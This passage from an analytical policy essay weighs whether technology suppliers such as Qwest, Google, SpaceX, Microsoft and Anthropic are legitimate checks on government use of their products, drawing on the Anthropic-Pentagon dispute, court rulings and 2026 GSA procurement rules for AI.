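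The earlier assurances were also weaker than they looked. Inspectors general from five agencies found that the surveillance program received too little legal review at the start, according to a New York Times story reproduced in the Office of Nancy Pelosi's *IGs' Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009).

Qwest, which provided local phone service in 14 western states, became known for refusing to give the government its customers' phone records. A lawyer for its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, told the Associated Press (2006) that the government had asked for the records in the fall of 2001 without a warrant or the surveillance court's approval. Nacchio concluded that handing them over would violate the Telecommunications Act. In a statement quoted by CBS News, the lawyer said Nacchio had also noticed a "disinclination on the part of the authorities to use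 any legal process". People familiar with the talks said in 2006 that Qwest's lawyers had asked the NSA to go to the surveillance court, and that the agency had refused because the court might disagree with it.

Qwest may have refused a permanent arrangement with the NSA after helping with a temporary one. The NSA draft describes a "Company E" whose chief executive agreed in February 2002 to supply call records for security at the Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City. The company's general counsel later decided against helping the agency. In emptywheel's *Olympic Fact-Checking of the NSA*, the blogger Marcy Wheeler presumes that Company E is Qwest but lists several conflicts among the published accounts. The Wall Street Journal reported that Qwest had worked with the FBI and the NSA to collect emails and text messages around the Games, according to KSL's *NSA was spying on Salt Lake City during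 Olympics*.

Nacchio later made an allegation that resembles Anthropic's. In court filings, he claimed that Qwest lost contracts with the NSA and other agencies after he turned down a request for calling records, according to ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO*. He dated that request to February 27, 2001, more than six months before the September 11 attacks, the Los Angeles Times' *Pre-9/11 wiretap bid is alleged* reported. But he made these claims while fighting insider-trading charges, and a jury convicted him on 19 counts. The judge ruled the issue irrelevant to the charges, so the trial did not test his claims.

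Qwest's refusal did not stop the program, though it may have left gaps in the records collected. Lawmakers who had received secret briefings described a database that was "enormous but incomplete", CBS News reported. USA Today first identified AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth as suppliers of bulk call records, but later said it could not confirm this for Verizon or BellSouth. Five members of the intelligence committees said officials had told them that AT&T cooperated (CBS News).

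A different company had more effect on how the government operated. After The New York Times exposed the program in December 2005, one of the firms supplying phone records told the NSA that it would prefer a court order. The agency's general counsel said this request led to the move to the surveillance court's Section 215 order of May 2006. The company got legal protection and a judge's involvement, and the NSA kept getting essentially the same records.

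By October 2007, customers had filed more than forty lawsuits against the companies, seeking hundreds of billions of dollars in total, and several state utility commissions had opened investigations. The companies struggled to defend themselves because the government insisted that whether they had helped at all was a state secret.

The Senate committee recommended immunity because the companies had relied in good faith on written assurances during an emergency. It also worried that without immunity they might refuse lawful requests in the future. But it recognized that phone companies have an "unparalleled ability" to demand proper legal papers before they help, and it wanted to preserve their incentive to do so. It therefore described the immunity as a one-time response to an unparalleled event.

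In July 2008, Congress granted immunity in the *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 Amendments Act of 2008*. The Congressional Research Service's *Retroactive Immunity Provided by the FISA Amendments Act of 2008* explains that the attorney general could seek dismissal of a suit by certifying that the company had received written assurances that the program was legal. The Ninth Circuit upheld this arrangement in *Hepting, et al. v. AT&T Corp., et al* (2011) but let litigation against the government continue, as Lawfare noted.

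The committee had a fair point that companies should not be held liable for a legal judgment the government made and kept secret. But the next company to receive such a letter could reasonably expect Congress to protect it too. Qwest had insisted on a court order, which gave it no legal advantage over companies that had complied.

### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its analysts had far more drone video than they could watch. It wanted software that would pick out vehicles, buildings and people. Google supplied some of this technology under an ordinary government contract, and hardly anyone argued that the program was illegal.

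Google's managers knew what the company was building, but most employees learned about it only in early 2018. Google said that the software flagged images for human review and was for "non-offensive uses". Employees who protested doubted that this label would do much to restrict the military once it had the software, since the same detections could help an officer choose a target. Several thousand employees signed a letter asking Pichai to cancel the work, and about a dozen resigned.

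Google could only withhold its own work. In June 2018 it told staff that it would not renew the contract, and it kept working until the contract expired the following year. It had neither the means nor the right to stop the Pentagon from continuing the program.

Other contractors, most prominently Palantir, carried on with Maven. There is no good public estimate of how long, if at all, Google's departure delayed the program.

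Nobody outside Google could have forced it to stay or leave. The employees had influence because they were hard to replace. Some military leaders criticized the company for withdrawing from Pentagon work while it pursued business in China. The protest's clearest result was Google's pledge not to build AI weapons, which the company has since abandoned.

### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX's power in Ukraine was far more immediate. After Russia invaded in February 2022, the Ukrainian government was exercising its right to defend itself and needed communications that Russia could not easily destroy. SpaceX provided Starlink, a satellite network that connects small ground terminals to the internet. Private donations and a contract with a US foreign aid agency paid for some of the service, and the Pentagon had begun buying it for Ukraine by June 2023, according to SBS's *'Ignorance and a big ego'*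 (2023).

In the best-known episode, Ukraine asked Elon Musk to enable Starlink coverage along the Crimean coast for a sea drone attack on the Russian fleet in September 2022, and he refused. Walter Isaacson, Musk's biographer, first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off coverage during the attack, but later corrected himself, because coverage had not reached the coast (Snopes (2023)).

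The corrected accounts still differ over how the coverage gap arose. Musk said there was no coverage to turn off. The Washington Post's correction, quoted by The Daily Wire, said he had "already disabled" coverage within 100 kilometers of the coast before the attack. According to KRDO, Isaacson wrote that Musk described the restriction as an earlier policy that "the Ukrainians did not know" about. If so, Ukraine planned an attack that relied on a service whose limits its supplier had not explained.

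Musk first said he refused because agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war" (Fortune (2023)). A few days later he added that US sanctions prohibited service in Russian-occupied territory without special permission. Both reasons can be true. If he refused because of the sanctions, he was obeying his own government, but his first reason makes him responsible for judging for himself how much risk of escalation Ukraine should take.

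Reuters described a more direct intervention in July 2025. It reported that Musk had ordered a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson around September 30, 2022, while Ukraine was trying to retake the region. Three people familiar with the order told Reuters that staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025), The Asian Age's reprint of the story, says surveillance drones went dark and artillery units struggled to aim. A Ukrainian military official blamed the outage for the failure to encircle a Russian position at Beryslav, though Ukraine later recaptured the town.

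SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" but did not identify any errors. A few months earlier, Musk had written that the company "would never do such a thing". Reuters could not establish what prompted the order or how long the outage lasted. Its sources believed that Musk feared Russia would respond with nuclear weapons. A former White House staff member said that some senior American officials shared that fear.

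SpaceX knew where its coverage ended, and in the Crimea case the Ukrainians told it what they planned to do. SpaceX could act within minutes, and Ukraine had no comparable service to switch to. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had never intended Ukraine to use Starlink "for offensive purposes" and had taken steps to prevent some uses. Ukraine still kept adding terminals and had received more than 50,000 by April 2025.

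Nobody held SpaceX to account during the Kherson outage, when Ukrainian officials called the Pentagon in a panic and got few explanations. Martha Lane Fox, a member of Britain's House of Lords, later objected that Musk's "whims" could determine who had access to vital infrastructure. Lori Garver, a former deputy head of NASA, wanted contractual assurances that he would not cut off the US government.

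### Microsoft and the Israeli surveillance unit

In August 2025 The Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that an Israeli military surveillance agency, Unit 8200, had stored a huge archive of Palestinians' recorded phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. On August 15, Microsoft (2025) said that its standard terms prohibited using Azure to store data from mass surveillance of civilians, and it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. Microsoft did not base its response on whether Israeli or international law allowed the collection.

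On September 25 Microsoft disabled some of the Israeli defense ministry's cloud storage and AI services. Brad Smith, the company's president, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including records of Azure storage in the Netherlands (Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

Microsoft relied on journalists to find out what a customer was storing on its computers. Its investigators read financial statements, internal documents and staff messages, but not the customer's files, because the company had promised not to look at those. Smith thanked The Guardian and acknowledged that some of its sources "had information we could not access". The promise was sensible, because a cloud provider that inspected its customers' files to enforce its terms would create a surveillance problem of its own. But it also meant that Microsoft had no direct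 way to detect a use that it had the technical power to cut off.

The unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands before Microsoft acted, within days of the August article, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to Guardian reporting quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's questions about this. If the sources were right, Microsoft's enforcement of its terms did not end the surveillance.

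Microsoft also kept most of its relationship with Israel. Smith said its cybersecurity work there would continue. No Azure for Apartheid, an employee protest group, complained that "the vast majority" of Microsoft's contract with the Israeli military was intact (TechYes).

Journalists, employees and campaigners pressured Microsoft, but none of them could compel it to act, and the company chose who would investigate it. Its competitors faced less scrutiny. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said neither Google nor Amazon had substantively answered its questions about their human rights commitments (EFF).

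### Knowledge, substitution and motive

| Case | What did the company know, and how? | What could it do? | What happened to the government's activity? | Who held the company to account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone companies | What the NSA asked for, and official assurances that it was lawful | Withhold access or demand a court order | It continued through other companies, later with court approval | Customers and state regulators, until Congress granted immunity |
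| Google | What it was building, but not every later use | Decline to renew | It continued with other contractors | Employees |
| SpaceX | Where coverage ended, and in Crimea what Ukraine planned | Limit or cut service immediately | The reported outage stalled one operation; Ukraine had no equivalent service | Almost nobody at the time |
| Microsoft | Storage and billing records, after press reports | Disable subscriptions | The unit reportedly moved its data | Journalists, employees and campaigners |

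None of these companies had both a clear view of the facts and a reliable account of the law. The phone companies came closest, because they held the records and received regular letters about legality, though without the legal reasoning. An AI developer can easily know less, as Anthropic does when it sees neither the Pentagon's prompts nor its legal opinions.

Refusal had the greatest effect where the customer had no alternative. Google and Microsoft could withdraw without leaving their customers helpless, so their decisions were easier to defend but less likely to change anything. SpaceX could affect a battle because Ukraine depended on it to resist an invasion, and that dependence also makes the company's decision the hardest to justify. Anyone who hopes that private suppliers will restrain governments faces the problem that a supplier able to stop a military operation can also stop a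 lawful and necessary one.

A company's refusal can still be useful even if the government finds a substitute. Microsoft's decision confirmed part of a story that outsiders would otherwise have had to take from anonymous sources, and the phone company that asked for a court order got judges involved. Neither action is known to have reduced the amount of surveillance.

The companies' motives were mixed, and it is usually hard to tell from the public record whether they acted on principle or out of self-interest. Qwest faced large fines if it broke privacy law. According to the NSA draft, another firm refused because it was worried about corporate liability. Google needed to keep its engineers, and Smith mentioned the "business value" of customers' trust in the same sentence as privacy. Self-interest can still be useful, since fear of a lawsuit gave the phone companies a reason to check whether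 the government was obeying the law. Musk's reported fear of nuclear war, however, was unrelated to what the law allowed.

### Where the comparison with AI models fails

Federal law required the phone companies to protect their customers' records, so the people under surveillance could sue them, at least until 2008. An AI developer usually has no relationship with the people whose data an agency feeds into its model, or with the people a military targets with the model's help. It may face much less legal risk for helping, and so have less reason to question the government's requests.

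The Starlink case is more relevant to OpenAI's cloud deployment, which the supplier could interrupt during an operation, and is a poor comparison for Claude Gov, which Anthropic cannot access after delivery. Even with a cloud deployment, a government can reduce the risk of interruption by keeping a second model ready, while Ukraine could not keep a second satellite network in reserve.

Project Maven was a single program with a fairly clear purpose, so Google could leave it without restricting anything else the Pentagon bought. The military might use the same general-purpose model to summarize maintenance reports and to search phone records. A developer that objects to one use has to write a rule that distinguishes it from all the others, or withdraw the whole product.

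A military also has to test a new model before relying on it, whereas recordings are the same on Amazon's servers as on Microsoft's. A developer's refusal could therefore disrupt the customer's work more than Microsoft's did, at least until a replacement is ready.

SpaceX and Microsoft limited foreign governments, so neither overrode the elected leaders of its own country. Only the phone companies and Google, like Anthropic, had to decide whether to refuse the US government. In both cases the government found other companies willing to do the work and did not formally label as security risks the companies that refused.

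## Is a private supplier a legitimate check on the executive's reading of the law?

Qwest and SpaceX both limited what a government could do in wartime, but only Qwest tried to leave the decision to a judge. It reportedly wanted the NSA to go to a court before taking the company's phone records. Musk himself decided to keep Starlink out of an attack on the Russian fleet, because he did not want SpaceX to be complicit.

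A check is a person or institution that can stop or slow someone else's use of power. It is legitimate if people have good reason to accept its decisions even when they think those decisions are wrong. A supplier could therefore be right about a particular use of its model and still not be a legitimate check.

### Five tests of legitimacy

The table applies five tests to a supplier that enforces its own restriction and to an executive acting on a legal opinion that no court has reviewed.

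| Test | The supplier | The executive |
|---|---|---|
| Authority: who gave it the right to decide? | It owns the product and may choose its customers, but nobody has asked it to interpret the law for the state | The Constitution and an election put the president in command of the armed forces, within the laws Congress passes |
| Accountability: who can punish or replace it? | Shareholders, customers and staff, but not voters | Voters and Congress, if they find out |
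| Competence: does it know enough? | It knows how the model fails, but often not what the mission is | It knows the mission and has expert lawyers, who work for officials hoping for a yes |
| Openness: can others see the decision and the reasons? | It can publish its restrictions, though trained limits are harder to see | It may keep the opinion secret |
| Correction: can others challenge the decision in time? | The government can buy elsewhere or dispute the contract | Courts and Congress can overrule it, sometimes years later |

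Few institutions do well on all five criteria. Voters cannot remove federal judges, who serve for life, yet most people accept their rulings. Judges hear both sides and publish their reasons, and a higher court can reverse them. Being unelected therefore does not automatically disqualify a supplier. But a company deciding what its own model may do has none of these safeguards unless it builds them into the contract.

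The executive has far more authority than any supplier, but only within the law. The 149 former judges who supported Anthropic told the appeals court that judges must keep the executive within the powers Congress gave it. That duty "does not go away" when officials invoke a national security statute, according to Above the Law's *Former Judges Practically Begging D.C. Circuit To Do The Right Thing* (2026). A memorandum from government lawyers cannot expand those powers. If it misreads a statute, a president who relies on it is acting without authority, and people outside the government may have no way to tell.

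Secrecy also weakens the executive's accountability. Voters could not judge the 2006 reading of "relevant" until 2013, when someone leaked it.

If a president misreads a surveillance law, courts and Congress have the right to correct him. A company does not gain that right because the executive has lost authority. The company can still refuse to take part, which requires much less authority than ruling on what the law means because it concerns only the company's own conduct. But if nobody else can do the work, refusing is hard to separate from ruling on the law, since it would stop the government almost as surely as a court order.

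### The case against the supplier

Judge Katsas closed the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion by arguing that war forces officials to choose between risks, and that a democracy gives that choice to people whom voters can remove. He described two "deeply sobering" possibilities. Overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and make military operations fail, while unconstrained ones could hallucinate targets. In his view, the president and the secretary of war "must determine how best to balance the competing risks", as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026).

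Hegseth made the same point more angrily in a post that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reproduced. He wrote that the commander in chief and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Thayer wants "those most accountable to the American people" to define the terms of war.

Citizens have no vote on who runs Anthropic, even if they think its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is wrong about autonomous weapons. If only a few companies can build the best models, their executives could have more influence over how the country fights than millions of voters do. That should worry even people who agree with Anthropic about surveillance.

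Anthropic's supporters can answer that officials keep the decision as long as they can buy from someone else. The former judges wrote that "no one is trying to force the Department to contract with Anthropic", KVIA reported. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors. If so, he could use a different model and balance the risks however he liked. Katsas was also writing about which risks to accept. Officials have wide freedom to choose among risks that the law lets them take, but an election does not give them the power to expand what the law allows by issuing a memorandum.

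Thayer's second objection is to "profit-seeking corporations". Executives answer to shareholders, so a company may keep a principle only while it is profitable. A restriction can also be good advertising, if customers such as hospitals and schools like a supplier that stands up to the military. Google's pledge not to build AI weapons lasted less than seven years, and the public had no say when the company adopted it or dropped it.

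But money usually pushes a supplier toward signing. Anthropic stood to lose billions of dollars by refusing. Amodei adds that the company had already given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He is not a neutral judge of his own company, but a firm that only wanted good publicity would be unlikely to make such expensive choices.

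Sincerity doesn't fully answer Thayer, because a sincere company executive is still unelected and may be harder to bargain with than a greedy one. It helps more if the supplier states its restriction openly, because the government can then decide whether to accept it without working out why the company wants it.

Once military planners have built a model into their routines, they also need to know before a mission whether they may use it. Even a clear ban leaves some cases uncertain, and the people interpreting it may be under fire. Thayer argues that a company cannot expect "the benefits of becoming embedded in military systems" while keeping a veto over lawful operations. Parloff reports that the government also feared that "undisclosed guardrails" might carry out Anthropic's "private view of morality" and endanger troops and civilians.

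A written ban is the limit a supplier can impose that is least likely to surprise anyone, because unexpected refusals come from training or filters, which an "any lawful use" clause leaves in place. Amodei wrote that, to the company's knowledge, the two bans had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude. But Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude, so it may not have heard about problems. The need for certainty is a good reason to demand precise wording and disclosure of trained limits, but a weaker reason to reject a ban on something the Pentagon says it has no plans to do.

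The remaining objection is that companies could use the same power for bad ends. A supplier that can refuse to help a government spy on its citizens can also refuse to help it defend an ally, perhaps because the owner has investments in the attacking country. It might also threaten to withdraw mid-war to get a higher price. One test for supporters of Anthropic's two restrictions is whether they would accept the same arrangement from a supplier whose politics they detest.

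People who support the exclusion should ask the same about the government's power to punish, because a future president could use that power against a supplier that Thayer admires. In October, 17 former officials, including the former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, urged the appeals court to rehear the case. They warned that its ruling gives administrations "authorization to punish any company that falls out of favor" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*).

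A bad supplier is also easier to replace than a bad administration, provided the supplier has competitors. If it has none, the objection is very hard to answer, and a government has good reason to avoid becoming that dependent on any company.

### The case for the supplier

Anthropic's simplest defense is that a company may decide what it sells. In a brief to the appeals court, quoted by the Society for the Rule of Law, former senior national security officials argued that Anthropic may "configure its products as it sees fit for lawful uses", just as the Pentagon may refuse to buy them. They also relied on the Constitution's ban on bills of attainder, laws that punish a named person or group without a trial. This argument is less persuasive because courts have generally applied the ban to legislatures, and Congress did not single out Anthropic.

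A company's freedom to choose its customers has limits. The law has long required railroads and phone companies to serve the public on equal terms, because people depended on them, and Congress could decide that some AI models are similar. A company may also turn down legal work, so its refusal is not evidence that the executive has misread the law.

A better reason to listen to a supplier is that it knows how its product fails. Amodei made this argument to the Pentagon in January, and he later wrote that without proper oversight, fully autonomous weapons could not exercise the judgment that professional troops show every day. A manufacturer that knows its crane tips over under heavy loads should tell the buyer, and few builders would consider that warning a veto over how they use the crane.

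But the crane's manufacturer does not know how urgently the builder needs to lift something. The Pentagon runs its own tests of Claude, and it is better placed than Anthropic to compare the model's error rate with the alternative, which might be an exhausted operator or no defense at all against a swarm of missiles. An unreliable weapon could still be the least bad choice. Anthropic knows enough about Claude to be entitled to a hearing, and to refuse to vouch for a use it thinks unsafe, but that knowledge does not make it a better judge of how much risk the country should accept.

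Suppliers and their officers also have good reason to form their own view of what is legal. If a secret legal opinion is wrong, a company that helped carry it out may have broken the law too, and its officers could go to prison. A Justice Department opinion makes the department unlikely to prosecute officials who relied on it, but foreign courts do not have to accept it. Four advocacy groups told the California court that the Pentagon's use of Claude already exposes Anthropic and its officers to possible prosecution at home and abroad, according to Center for Constitutional Rights' *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court* (2026).

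Suppliers may know too little to judge well whether a particular military use is lawful. Criminal liability for helping someone else usually requires some awareness of what that person is doing, and Anthropic sees neither the Pentagon's prompts nor its legal opinions. Its ignorance may protect it in court, but would also make any objection to a particular use partly guesswork. And a military with thousands of contractors could not operate if each had to approve the legal basis for every mission. The complicity argument is strongest for uses that a supplier can identify in advance and rule out in general terms.

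Finally, the other checks are often weak in wartime. The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, filed a brief on the gaps in surveillance law with their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). They argue that no statute stops agencies from buying data about Americans that would otherwise require a warrant or court order. They add that intelligence agencies interpret the constitutional protection for such data narrowly, and that the existing rules are hard to enforce.

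Two cases show how hard it is to challenge government surveillance in court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was about to intercept their communications. In *Wikimedia Foundation v. NSA* (2021), an appeals court ended another challenge because hearing it would have put state secrets at risk.

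Judges are especially cautious during a war. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion. It called the harm to the company "relatively contained" and was more worried about judges managing "how, and through whom" the Pentagon gets AI during a conflict. If a legal opinion is secret and courts are reluctant to intervene, a supplier might be one of the few outsiders able to refuse.

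But secrecy handicaps suppliers too. Members of Congress eventually got to read the opinion on the boat strikes, but there is no sign that any contractor did. And unlike a lawsuit or a hearing, a supplier's refusal cannot produce a public ruling or a new statute that binds the government whichever model it uses.

The ACLU and CDT called Anthropic's *advocacy* for surveillance limits critical to the public interest, which is a narrower position than defending a corporate veto. A company that explains publicly why a use worries it informs voters, legislators and judges, who still make the decision. This role is much easier to justify than enforcing a ban, because a supplier needs no authority over anyone to speak.

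### Unreliable, illegal or wrong?

A supplier that says its model should not do something might mean that the model would do it badly, that doing it would be illegal, or that doing it would be immoral. These claims deserve different amounts of deference, and Amodei's February 26 statement mixes them.

Amodei's case against fully autonomous weapons is mostly about reliability. Testing can support or refute that claim, and it should no longer hold once the model improves enough. His offer to help improve such weapons suggests that he does not regard them as wrong in principle. But he did not name an error rate or a test that would persuade Anthropic to lift its ban. Until a supplier does that, the customer cannot tell whether the limit is technical or permanent.

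Courts should decide claims about legality. A company's lawyers may read a statute better than the government's do, but they have no special right to have their reading prevail. The 17 former officials objected that the Pentagon had never explained how it could lawfully conduct mass domestic surveillance, and had not reconciled lethal autonomous weapons with the US commitment to keep military AI within international law. The Pentagon can reply that it planned neither use, and that a clause allowing only lawful uses would exclude them if they are illegal, but this reply depends on its own lawyers reading the law correctly.

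Anthropic justifies its surveillance ban differently, by arguing that the law has not caught up with AI. Amodei thus accepts that the government may be reading the law correctly, and objects to what the law allows. The ban might block a program based on a bad legal opinion, but it would apply equally to one that Congress and the Supreme Court had both approved. It therefore limits the government's conduct, and checks its legal interpretation only incidentally. A contract that held officials to their published legal positions would come much closer to checking how they interpret the law.

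The remaining justification is moral. Amodei called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", and Anthropic told the district court that dropping its limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The former national security officials described such views as "conscientious beliefs". A moral belief can be an excellent reason to withhold one's own work, and the army may excuse a conscientious objector from fighting, but such a belief doesn't give anyone control over other people's work.

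Both sides have an incentive to blur these differences, because the public tends to trust engineers about error rates and generals about threats. A company might present a moral objection as a safety warning, and a department might present its annoyance over a contract term as a security risk.

### Refusing, setting terms and interfering

Whether an objection is legitimate also depends on what the supplier does about it. The table gives a judgment for each combination of objection and action. These judgments may differ from what current law allows.

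| What the supplier does | "The model is too unreliable" | "The use is illegal" | "The use is legal but wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to sell | Legitimate | Legitimate | Legitimate |
| Sells with public conditions | Legitimate, especially if it names the evidence that would change its mind | Legitimate if a court or another neutral body can settle disputes | Legitimate while the government can buy elsewhere |
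| Refuses a later change | Legitimate if it shares its test results | Legitimate if it keeps supplying what it already promised | Doubtful if it promised the change or the military has no substitute |
| Interferes during an operation | It should warn the operator, since a sudden shutdown could cost lives | It may openly stop helping with an obvious and serious crime | Not legitimate |

Published terms pass more of the tests than private ones. The Pentagon knew about Anthropic's special terms for military work, but nobody else could read them in full. If a supplier publishes its terms, Congress and the public can also object to them, and competitors can offer different ones.

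Refusing a later change is harder to judge, because the military may already rely on the supplier. Suppose a company signs a two-year contract to provide a model for intelligence analysis. After six months, government lawyers adopt a new reading of surveillance law, and the Pentagon asks for a version that no longer refuses the newly permitted searches. The company never promised to follow a reading of the law that did not exist when it signed. It can reasonably decline to build the new version, provided it keeps supporting the old one and gives the Pentagon time to find another supplier.

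The answer would be different if the company had promised to adjust the model on request, as Google reportedly did for its filters. Refusing would then break that promise, and the company would need a better reason than having changed its mind.

Interference is the hardest to defend, but an absolute rule against it would go too far. Soldiers have a duty to disobey clearly criminal orders, and it would be strange if a supplier's engineers had to help carry out such orders. If OpenAI's cleared staff saw an officer using their system to target hospital patients, they would be right to stop helping.

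A soldier who disobeys an order on legal grounds does so openly and can face a court-martial, where the prosecution and the defense argue over whether the order was legal. A supplier's engineers should likewise tell the commander what they are refusing to do, report it to someone with authority to investigate, and accept the legal consequences. They should leave other functions running, because troops elsewhere may depend on those functions for protection. If they secretly altered the model instead, nobody could question their judgment or correct it in time. A disputed legal memorandum would not be enough to justify stopping, because engineers who see only a few requests may not know the facts it depends on.

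### Opposing both the veto and the punishment

Someone can think that a company should not decide how the military fights and also that the government should not punish it for asking for limits. Much of the support for Anthropic concerned only the punishment. Former military and intelligence officials and academics, including the former CIA director Michael Hayden and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, said in an open letter that using a supply-chain law against a domestic company "sets a dangerous precedent", Gizmodo reported. They argued that the designation exists to keep out foreign adversaries, which someone could accept while still thinking that Anthropic should have agreed to the Pentagon's terms.

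Newsday (2026) reports that Microsoft and 22 former high-ranking military officials, including former secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force, also asked a court to block the designation. This group is hard to describe as hostile to military authority.

Rozenshtein, the Minnesota law professor, also did not fully agree with either side. He supported Anthropic against the exclusion, even though he thought the Defense Production Act slightly favored a demand for Claude without the two restrictions. That was a legal prediction, and he may not want the government to use that power. But it shows that a scholar can doubt a company's right to insist on its terms and still oppose labeling it a security risk.

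The four advocacy groups in the California case filed in support of neither party. Michael De Dora of Access Now, a digital rights group, said that neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon "gets to define for themselves" what use of AI in targeting is safe or lawful. The groups thought Anthropic's limits were far too weak. Maddy Batt of Tech Justice Law pointed out that a ban on mass surveillance of Americans leaves non-citizens in the United States unprotected.

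The groups also argued that AI now recommends targets so quickly that the people approving them are little more than "rubber stamps". They alleged war crimes and cited an estimate that more than 1,200 civilians had died in the US bombing of Iran, in which they said the Pentagon used Claude. The estimate covers the whole campaign and does not show how many deaths, if any, Claude caused. Neither court ruled on the war crimes allegation.

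Their criticism points to a weakness that Hegseth and Thayer do not mention. A supplier's restrictions protect only the people its executives had in mind when writing the restrictions. An Iranian civilian has no more influence over Anthropic's usage policy than over the Pentagon's legal opinions, and may be at greater risk from an approved strike than from a fully autonomous one.

### Does a refusal matter if rivals accept the work?

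OpenAI, Google and xAI have all agreed to lawful-use terms, so Anthropic's refusal has not left the Pentagon without advanced AI. The refusal has probably done little to limit what the military can do, beyond imposing delay and the cost of switching suppliers.

A refusal can matter even if someone else would step in, because individuals and companies are responsible for what they do themselves. Anthropic's public refusal also drew attention to two uses that the law leaves largely open. But a company that leaves loses whatever influence it had. OpenAI can argue that by signing, it kept its own filters running and its engineers close enough to notice misuse.

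A ban would have a much greater effect if every leading developer adopted it. But a supplier's best defense against the democratic objection is that the government can buy elsewhere, which would no longer be true if the whole industry adopted the ban. Industry executives would then be setting national policy, however sensible the ban. They would need Congress or another public body to endorse it, whereas a single company with competitors does not.

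The exclusion may also affect how the remaining suppliers behave. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four technology trade groups warned that companies would "rationally recalculate" whether selling to the government is worth the risk. The groups have reason to exaggerate, since their members want government contracts on good terms, and eight companies still signed classified agreements after Anthropic's exclusion. The likelier harm is that suppliers will keep selling to the government but be less candid with it. After seeing Anthropic's contract objections and its question about an operation used as evidence against Anthropic, a company may hesitate to tell the Pentagon that its own model is not ready for a task.

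## Could Congress or purchasing rules set the limits instead?

Congress could write limits on military AI into law, and the executive branch could write them into its purchasing rules. The executive branch wrote several new rules for AI suppliers in 2026, but they mostly restrict what a supplier may do to a model and place few new limits on what the government may do with it.

### The central purchasing office's clause

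The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that federal agencies can use. On March 6, 2026, a week after Trump told agencies to stop using Claude, GSA released a draft contract clause for AI purchases. The clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable license to use a supplier's system "for any lawful Government purpose".

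Under the draft, a system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but the supplier would not have had to retrain the model or alter its weights. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) concluded that the rule would affect filters and other guardrails that work while the model runs. A supplier could have complied by switching off the filters that enforced its own policies. It's less clear what would have happened to refusals trained into the model, which the draft seemed to forbid without requiring anyone to remove them.

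GSA published a revised draft on June 17, after strong criticism from industry. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) reported in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the draft dropped both the lawful-purpose license and the ban on refusals. The new license was "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in each contract, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). The license covered only commercially available features, so a supplier could presumably deliver its ordinary product without removing the model's refusals.

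GSA has now issued the clause as a "class deviation", which lets an agency depart from its standard regulations before it has finished writing new ones. The clause took effect on October 19, and formal rulemaking is still to come. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes many changes from the June version but does not mention GSA restoring the two provisions it had dropped.

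| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Any lawful government purpose | The work defined in the contract | No reported return to the March wording |
| Refusals | None based on the supplier's discretionary policies, but no duty to retrain | Ban removed | No reported return of the ban |
| Accuracy and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the administration's principles | A duty to "ensure" that the model follows them | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
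| Weaker guardrails | Supplier gives notice within seven days | Supplier gives notice within seven days | Supplier gives notice within seven days |

The final clause overrides any supplier terms that conflict with it, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Under the March draft, such an override would have nullified a supplier's usage policy. It matters much less if the government's license covers only the work in the contract, because a ban on other uses would not conflict with the clause.

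The clause also limits what a supplier can see. The March draft required "eyes off" handling, which let the supplier's staff look at government data only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident. The June version kept limits on human access. These limits sensibly protect confidential data, but they make it harder for a supplier to notice when an agency is breaking the supplier's terms.

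On October 27, GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic to offer federal agencies 40% off Claude usage with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). The Pentagon was still excluding Claude at the time.

### "Truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality"

The Pentagon's October guidance concerns a different aspect of a model's behavior. It carries out Trump's July 2025 order on "Preventing Woke AI", which set two principles for language models that agencies buy. Models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. They must also be neutral, meaning developers may not deliberately build in "partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

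In December 2025, the White House budget director told agencies how to apply the order (Vought, 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*). According to the law firm McCarter & English (2026), agencies had to add terms to new contracts, change existing ones where practicable, and update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026.

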